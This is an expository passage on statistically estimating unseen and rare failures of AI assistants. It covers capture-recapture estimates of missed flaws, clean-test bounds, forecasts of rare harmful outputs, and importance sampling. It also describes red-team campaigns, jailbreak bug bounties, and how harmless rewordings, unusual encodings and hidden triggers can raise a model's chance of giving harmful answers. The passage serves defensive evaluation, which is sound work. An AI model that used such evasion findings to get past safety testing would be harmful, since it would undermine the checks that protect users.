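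Shared habits make the covariance positive, which raises the overlap between the teams' findings. Because the overlap is the denominator of the estimate, the estimate comes out too low. If a manager tells the teams to look in different places, the overlap is too small and the estimate comes out too high. Flaws that neither team could find are a worse problem than shared habits, since another 50 flaws that only appear in Persian messages would not change any of the reported numbers.

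The shop in the example could correct the error by applying the formula to each language group separately, which gives 60 and 80. But the 80 depends on a single shared flaw. Recruiting teams with different languages and tools would probably help more.

With more than two teams, Chao's approach applies again. If $t$ teams take part, $Q_1$ is the number of flaws that only one team found and $Q_2$ the number that exactly two found. The number of flaws that nobody found is then at least about

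$$\frac{t-1}{t} \cdot \frac{Q_1^2}{2 Q_2} .$$

For the original two teams, $Q_1 = 46$ and $Q_2 = 12$, which gives 44, close to the 42 from the overlap method.

### The definition of a class

The shop can get almost any discovery probability by changing its classes. If every distinct text is its own class, most messages are singletons and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only classes are stock, prices and everything else, the estimate is zero. Both figures are correct for their classes, but neither is useful, because the first set of classes separates harmless rewordings and the second groups together messages with real differences. The most useful classes group messages that the assistant handles alike, but these are hard to define in advance.

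Sorting messages into classes is also prone to mistakes. Böhme cites a study in which experts compared pairs of bumblebee pictures and judged correctly only 60% of the time whether both showed the same species. Even rare mistakes matter, because they tend to create singletons. Suppose a classifier wrongly puts 50 of the 10,000 messages each in its own class. The error rate is only 0.5%, but $f_1$ rises from 120 to 170, which raises the discovery probability from 1.2% to 1.7% and doubles Chao's bound from 180 to 361.

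### Counting what a language model can produce

KnowSum, a method from Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applies the same kind of statistics to a model's output. It works in five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Check the answers against databases and discard the invented ones.
3. Merge different names for the same thing.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice and so on.
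5. Estimate how many more would appear with further questions.

In one experiment, nine models each answered 30,000 queries, listing 20 mathematical theorems per query. The last step was to estimate how many new theorems each model would name in another 3 million queries.

The classical formula for $t$ times as much further data, by Good and Toulmin, is

$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

It works well when $t$ is at most 1. At $t = 100$ it becomes $100 f_1 - 10{,}000 f_2 + 1{,}000{,}000 f_3$ and so on, so a single extra theorem with three mentions would raise the estimate by a million. The smoothed Good-Turing estimator stops after $k$ terms and multiplies each by a probability that shrinks quickly:

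$$\hat{N}_{\text{unseen}}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} -(-t)^s \; P\!\left[ \mathrm{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s \right] f_s .$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(k, 1/(t+1))$ is the number of successes in $k$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/(t+1)$. With $t = 100$ and $k = 6$, the sum begins $5.8 f_1 - 14.3 f_2 + 19.0 f_3$, which is far more stable. But with $k = 10$ it begins $9.5 f_1 - 41.8 f_2 + 110.6 f_3$, so the result depends heavily on $k$. Li and colleagues chose between 6, 8 and 10 by cross-validation, trying each value on held-back data.

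They also used a narrow and a broad definition of what counts. The narrow definition of a theorem requires the word "theorem" in the name, while the broad one also accepts lemmas, laws, formulas and other related terms. The narrow definition of a disease covers only diseases of particular body parts.

| Model and subject | Narrow: seen | Narrow: estimated total | Broad: seen | Broad: estimated total |
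|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, theorems | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| DeepSeek-V3, theorems | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, theorems | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |
| Mistral 7B, diseases | 489 | 1,723 | 859 | 1,276 |

In the last three rows, the estimated total is larger for the narrow definition than for the broad one, which is impossible because everything that meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one. This happened in three of the paper's 18 comparisons. Extrapolating to 100 times the data is probably too ambitious. The answers were also not fully independent, since a model that lists 20 theorems usually avoids repeating itself.

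The paper concludes that typically only 20 to 50% of a model's knowledge appears in its output. Fewer than half of the paper's estimates for theorems and diseases fall in that range, and for some models the estimate is over 95%.

The same steps could help testers when the assistant's answers vary at random. A tester could ask it the lamp question 1,000 times, sort the wrong answers by kind and estimate how many kinds have yet to appear. The estimate would apply only to that question.

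### Blind-spot mass

A class that appears once in the log is no longer unseen, but one example is hardly enough to test it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a minimum number of examples, $\tau$, and ask how much of a system's future input will fall into classes with fewer than that. If $P(x)$ is the probability of class $x$ and $N_n(x)$ is its count among $n$ examples, the blind-spot mass is

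$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x) \, \mathbb{1}[N_n(x) < \tau] .$$

With $\tau = 1$, this is the ordinary discovery probability.

They tested the idea on movement data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With $\tau = 5$, the blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both. They take the match as evidence that the problem is not specific to one application.

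The paper presents the measure as a Good-Turing method, but its reported figures replace $P(x)$ with the observed frequency $N_n(x)/n$. A class that never appeared has an observed frequency of zero, so unseen classes add nothing to the total. For $\tau = 1$, this calculation gives zero for any dataset. In the shop's case, the two approaches give:

| Minimum number of examples | With observed frequencies | With Good-Turing estimates |
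|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $f_1/n$ = 1.2% |
| 2 | $f_1/n$ = 1.2% | $(f_1 + 2f_2)/n$ = 2.0% |

The observed-frequency estimate for $\tau$ equals the Good-Turing estimate for $\tau - 1$. For the hospital data at $\tau = 5$, the two methods differ by at most a few percentage points. The difference matters most at $\tau = 1$, where the estimate concerns only unseen classes.

The hospital figure means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis group with fewer than five members, which is unsurprising with so few admissions and so many diagnoses. The sensor figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the data. They had 1,674 short recordings, and the five activities whose counts they list each had between 122 and 307, far above the minimum of five. The blind-spot mass reached 0.949 only when they also split the activities finely by sensor tilt and movement intensity. In a second sensor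 dataset, similar splits turned 14 classes into 44 and then 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. It therefore looks like a coincidence that the chosen levels of detail gave 0.949 for both the hospital and sensor data.

A large blind-spot mass also doesn't mean that a system performs badly. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{Acc} = (1 - B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{supported}} + B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}} .$$

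If $B = 0.95$ and the system is 99% accurate on well-supported classes, its overall accuracy is about 52% if it gets half of the blind cases right and about 97% if it gets 97% of them right. A language model correctly handles many kinds of message that its testers never tried, so the shop would have to measure accuracy on rare classes separately.

### Searchers who learn and attackers who choose

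All these estimates assume that the source of the inputs stays the same. A fuzzer such as AFL violates this assumption because it creates new inputs by modifying earlier ones that reached new code. Ten minutes into the image-library run, its tests had executed 70.5% of the code. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%, apparently because AFL had found an input that opened up a new part of the program.

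Böhme expects this bias to fade because a fuzzer finds fewer and fewer new files to keep and eventually samples from a fixed collection. There is little reason to expect the same of human attackers, who read about one another's tricks and can switch to a new approach at any time. A plateau in a red team's findings may only mean that the team has run out of ideas.

In the extreme case, some testing programs work out a new path through the code for every input, so every path is a singleton and $f_1/n$ stays at 100% until they stop. Böhme says his framework doesn't apply to these programs. A competition that pays only for new kinds of attack would similarly inflate the number of singletons. If it pays by the number of successes instead, participants reuse attacks, which makes the discovery probability look too low.

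The shop's 1.2% also applies only to its usual customers. If 1% of future messages came from attackers who always found an unseen class, the share of messages in new classes would rise to about 2.2%, and nearly half of those messages would come from attackers.

### Real prompt logs and red-team findings

No published study seems to have applied these estimators to a real log of prompts or to a red team's findings, although the data exist. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 attacks by human testers, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) draws on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. The idea may be spreading, since *CoFiBreak* (2026), a paper on automated jailbreaking, cites an ecology article on measuring the number of species.

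Red-teaming papers usually count what the testers found. Wei and colleagues, for example, report the number of unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time. Böhme warns that when testers fit a curve to such counts to estimate the total, different curves can fit equally well and level off at vastly different values. The estimators in this section require the number of times testers found each vulnerability.

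Companies often discard this information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty in which Anthropic received 113 jailbreak reports, 17 of which were not applicable. To estimate how many weaknesses the participants missed, Anthropic would need to know how many of the other 96 reports described the same weakness. If a company deletes duplicates, every flaw appears to have been found only once. For the 58 flaws that the shop's two teams found, $f_2$ would be zero, and the version of Chao's formula for that case, $f_1(f_1 - 1)/2$, would give an estimate of 1,653 missing flaws instead of about 42.

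A company with a log can easily test the method by checking the prediction from Böhme's formula against new messages. The formula predicts about 88 new classes in the shop's next 10,000 messages. If 150 appear, either the messages have changed or the rare classes are much more numerous than the formula assumes, and the shop should not rely on its 1.2% estimate.

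## How often will rare failures appear in use?

A test can also find no failures at all, and the company then wants to know how many to expect once customers use the product. Suppose the shop draws 520 messages at random from its logs and the assistant answers all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is $p$, a test of $n$ independent messages comes out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

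$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 520 messages the bound is 3/520, or 0.58%, so the clean result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 5,800 failures in a million similar messages. The bound means only that a higher rate would have produced a clean test less than one time in 20. If the test had found one failure, the bound would have been about 4.7/520, or 0.91%.

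Clean tests are weak evidence against rare failures because they would probably have been clean anyway. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint by Bandana Kaur of the security company APIsec, gives the chance of a clean test for several sizes and failure rates:

| Chance of a clean test (%) | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
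| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would usually complete it without failing.

### Trials that are not independent

If the shop's 520 messages were 52 questions in ten wordings each, they would contain less information than 520 unrelated messages, because a model that fails on one wording of a question is more likely to fail on another. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of messages in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so the 520 messages are equivalent to about 274 independent ones and the bound rises to about 1.1%. This is a rough guide, and for published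 figures Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the grouping.

To predict how often users will see failures, the company also has to count harmful responses, not just prompts, because users receive responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

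### How far a clean test can shift the odds

Kaur also calculates how much a clean test should change somebody's mind. The calculation compares two possible failure rates, an elevated rate $p_u$ and an acceptable rate $r p_u$, where $r$ is a fraction such as 0.5. A clean test is more likely at the acceptable rate, so it lowers the odds of the elevated one. To multiply those odds by a factor $\tau$ or less, the test needs

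$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln[(1-p_u)/(1-r p_u)]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u (1-r)}$$

independent prompts. With $p_u$ = 1%, $r$ = 0.5 and $\tau$ = 0.5, that is 138 prompts. Somebody who had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the 1% rate at one in three. This is a modest achievement, since the test only favors 0.5% over 1% and ignores every other rate. The 3/n bound for the same 138 prompts is 2.2%.

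The required number grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure:

| Elevated rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives the factor $\tau$ from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the clean test has to cut them to 1 to 100.

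Every testing budget therefore has an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean test can't halve the odds that the failure rate is elevated if that elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures than that, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

According to the preprint, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 1% and a safer model's rate of 0.5%, a test with no failures shifts the odds toward the safer model by a factor of about 14, and a test with one failure shifts them the same way by a factor of about 7. The 1% rate would produce about five failures and the 0.5% rate two or three, so even one failure favors the safer model. When failures are rarer, a single failure is the stronger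 evidence. At an elevated rate of 1 in 10,000, it nearly doubles the odds of the elevated rate, while a test with no failures lowers them by less than 3%.

### Why attack success is a poor measure

The same reasoning applies to red teams. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

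$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

| Chance of breaking an unsafe model | Chance of breaking an acceptable model | Effect of one failed campaign on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | divided by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | divided by 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | none |

All three campaigns have the same attack success rate against unsafe models. A campaign that breaks every model equally often can still find bugs to fix, but its failure to break a particular model is no reason to trust that model. The campaign in the first row is very efficient, because if the elevated rate were 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as far.

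These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. A developer can estimate $q_1$ by running the campaign against a model it knows is unsafe. Estimating $q_0$ requires a model it knows is acceptable, which is close to what the test was supposed to establish. There are also fewer trials than messages, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last answer, has run one campaign rather than 100 independent trials.

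### Forecasting from the worst queries

A clean test treats all its passes alike, although some of them were probably closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures that the test did not find. Their work at Anthropic relies on each query's elicitation probability (its chance of producing the failure). The forecast has five steps:

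1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the traffic that the product will receive.
2. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each query.
3. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share $S$ of queries that score at least as high (1/1,000 for the highest, 2/1,000 for the next and so on).
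5. Fit a straight line to the ten points, $\log S = a\psi + b$, and extend it to rarer queries.

The line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the highest values in large samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, whose tail is straight on this scale, and then test experimentally whether it fits.

To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, set $S = 1/n$. Since $\log(1/n) = -\log n$,

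$$-\log n = a\psi_n + b \;\Rightarrow\; \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

The paper prints $\log n - b$ in place of $\log n + b$, which is a sign slip.

Suppose the top 1 in 100 of the shop's queries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 0.001. A line through these two points has $a = -8.0$ and $b = -22.4$:

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
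|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 (forecast) |

A shortcut gives the same answer. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reduced $-\log_{10} p$, the number of zeros in the probability, from 4 to 3, multiplying it by 3/4. Each further tenfold step multiplies it by 3/4 again, to 2.25 and then 1.69. With the sign as printed, the forecast for 1 in 10,000 would have been 98%.

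The worst of 100,000 queries fails only 2% of the time in this example, but if customers send each of the 1,000 worst queries once, the same line gives about a 40% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk, and they found that it can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both (the models before safety training), all from 2024.

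The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a product look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A team using the method would benefit from repeating the forecast with several samples to see how much it changes.

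Measuring a small elicitation probability by sampling takes thousands of answers per query, so in most of these experiments the researchers instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries. Larger tests of this kind need a way to measure small probabilities with less computation.

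### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. Each model answered each request once with its most likely tokens, then 10,000 times with random sampling. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

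| Requests with at least one harmful answer (%) | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 look almost equally safe after one answer, but they differ by 37 points after 10,000. A company that compared them with one answer each would have had little reason to prefer either.

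Mistakes by the judge could account for some of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfect model. The judge must have made mistakes less often than that on Olmo's answers, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests, but it may have made more mistakes on other models' answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. Anyone who samples this heavily should have people check some of the flagged answers.

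### Importance sampling

Repeated sampling is expensive. If a failure has probability 0.0001, estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly a million answers. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from a second model, the proposal model, which fails more often. It then gives each answer a weight to correct for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the chance that the original model gives answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the proposal model's chance, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

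$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q .$$

Suppose the proposal model fails 10% of the time and gives every failing answer 1,000 times as often as the original model does. In 1,000 answers there will be about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The importance sampling estimate of the original model's failure rate is then 100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 10% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about a million answers to be as accurate.

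Real proposal models raise some failures much more than others. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Suppose half of the failures are of a kind that the proposal model produces only once in a million answers. The original model produces them with probability 0.00005, so each has a weight of 50. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost always contain none of them, and the estimated total failure probability will be 0.00005, half the true figure. About one sample in 1,000 will include one, and the estimate will be about 0.05, 500 times too high. The method is right on average, but a tester who runs it once will probably get an answer that is too low and looks precise.

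Angell and colleagues used a less safe version of each model as its proposal and chose the version that gave the steadiest estimates. Their results matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. The comparison can't confirm much smaller probabilities, because they checked against 10,000 plain samples and left out queries where those samples contained no failures. One estimate in the paper is 5 × 10⁻¹², far below anything sampling could verify.

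The method also needs the model's weights, so the shop could not use it on a model it accesses through an API. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that testing agents with importance sampling causes many failures during the test itself, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. An agent that can delete files should be tested this way only in a simulation.

### Harmless rewording

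Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguard. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. With Phi-4, one request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, but its worst rewording had a 19% chance.

The worst of 25 estimates is partly a matter of luck, so they drew new answers to check. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer was:

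| Model | Original wording (%) | Worst rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 61 |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17 | 64 |

Safety therefore depends on a prompt's wording, much as the models' answers depend on format, as described earlier. An elicitation probability applies only to one exact text, so even a very precise measurement is little help in predicting what happens when the next customer words the same question differently. With a fixed budget, a tester would probably learn more from 400 answers to each of 25 wordings than from 10,000 answers to one.

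### Newer methods for rarer failures

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would still occur about 2,500 times a day. The paper estimates the probability of rare failures without a proposal model. Its method starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, copies the ones that seem to be heading for a failure and drops some of the others. Each partial answer has a weight, which the method adjusts so that copying doesn't change the total.

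For example, suppose two of 100 partial answers look risky, and each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01. The program turns the two into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0004 each and reduces the other 98 to 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the risky copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. The estimate is correct on average even if the program is bad at recognizing risky answers, though a single run is then less reliable. Because every answer comes from the original model, testers can reuse the sample if they change the definition of a failure.

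Yang and colleagues train the proposal model instead and have measured probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. They tested simple events, such as certain tokens appearing in the output, whose true probability they could establish independently. The models were small (GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2). The method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for rare answers by changing existing ones step by step, found none of Yang and colleagues' events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. These results don't yet show that anyone can measure the probability of a one-in-a-billion policy breach in a current chatbot.

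### Random inputs instead of random answers

Wu and Hilton (2024) stated an earlier version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They call it low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a random input from a precisely defined distribution will produce a particular output. Their model always chooses its most likely token, so the randomness comes from the input.

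The experiment used three tiny models with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per source. They then picked output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produce the rare token, much like red teaming, gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation instead uses the model's internal values on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach the values that produce the token. Its best version splits the internal values from each run into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial samples. This version beat plain sampling but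 not importance sampling. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), finds that the two parts are not independent, which mainly leads to overestimates for rare events.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search can miss failures that exist. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled number that nobody can trace back to the original text. Searching for an input that produces a given hash is hopeless, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate because hashes behave like random numbers. If a language model had a failure with a trigger hidden this well, red teamers would be unlikely to find it.

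### Do future queries resemble the tested ones?

The 3/n bound and the forecasts both assume that evaluation queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and the experiments hardly test this. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same generator, so they matched by construction. Angell and colleagues predicted the risk of "unseen" queries after randomly assigning 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to evaluation and 70% to deployment. If they split the rewordings and not the original requests, nearly every unseen query had about seven other rewordings of the same request in the evaluation set.

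A forecast can fail even if the source of the queries never changes. Suppose one in 5,000 of the shop's messages contains an unusual encoding that makes the assistant fail half the time. A sample of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of missing this encoding. The line through the ordinary messages would put the worst of 10,000 at 0.006, when it is really 0.5. The ten highest scores can reveal a trend among similar messages, but not a separate group that the sample doesn't contain. The Good-Turing estimate from the previous section can help by measuring how much traffic such groups might account for.

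If the source of messages changes, the tested messages set no limit on the new failure rate without a further assumption, such as that no message is more than $c$ times as common in use as it was in the test. Under that assumption, the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the rate in the test. With $c = 3$, the shop's bound would rise from 0.58% to 1.7%. No value of $c$ is large enough to cover an encoding that the test never included.

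Public benchmarks differ greatly from ordinary traffic. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries, using a similarity score based on shared words. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and only 0.057 with the real queries. The benchmarks could still be good tests of attacks, since attackers' messages don't resemble ordinary traffic either, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

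### When attackers adapt

If an attacker finds the query that fails 2% of the time, being a one-in-100,000 query no longer makes it safe for the shop. An attacker who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of causing at least one failure. The adaptive tests described earlier showed that attackers can also find queries that a fixed sample would not contain.

A reproduced failure still proves that the tested version can fail. The elicitation probability of an exact text also stays the same whoever sends it, as long as the model, its settings and the rest of the conversation don't change. The shop can therefore use it to decide how many attempts to allow before it blocks an account. At $p = 0.0001$, 100 attempts give an attacker a 1% chance of causing a failure, and 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance. These figures don't apply to attackers who change the text each time.

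The bound for ordinary customers also survives if the shop keeps the two kinds of traffic apart. Suppose a new encoding appears in a share $s$ of messages. Even if the assistant fails on every one of them, the overall failure rate is at most

$$(1-s) \times 0.58\% + s .$$

If the encoding makes up 0.1% of messages, this is 0.68%, hardly worse than before. At 5% of messages it is 5.6%, and the old test is almost irrelevant. The encoding's share of messages can therefore matter more than the fact that the shop doesn't know how the assistant handles it. This reasoning applies only to counting failures, so a small share isn't reassuring if a single failure would be a disaster.

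The shop has to notice the encoding before it can measure its share of traffic. By the same rule of three, a random sample of 3,000 logged messages has a 95% chance of including anything that makes up 0.1% of traffic, though a person reading the sample on screen would miss invisible characters. The shop can then write 300 varied messages in the new encoding and test them. If all pass, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, but only for messages like the ones the shop wrote.

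Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the forecast during deployment, so that rising scores can give warning before the first failure. That should work when what customers send changes gradually, but it will not help against an attacker who develops a message on a private copy of an open model and then sends it once.
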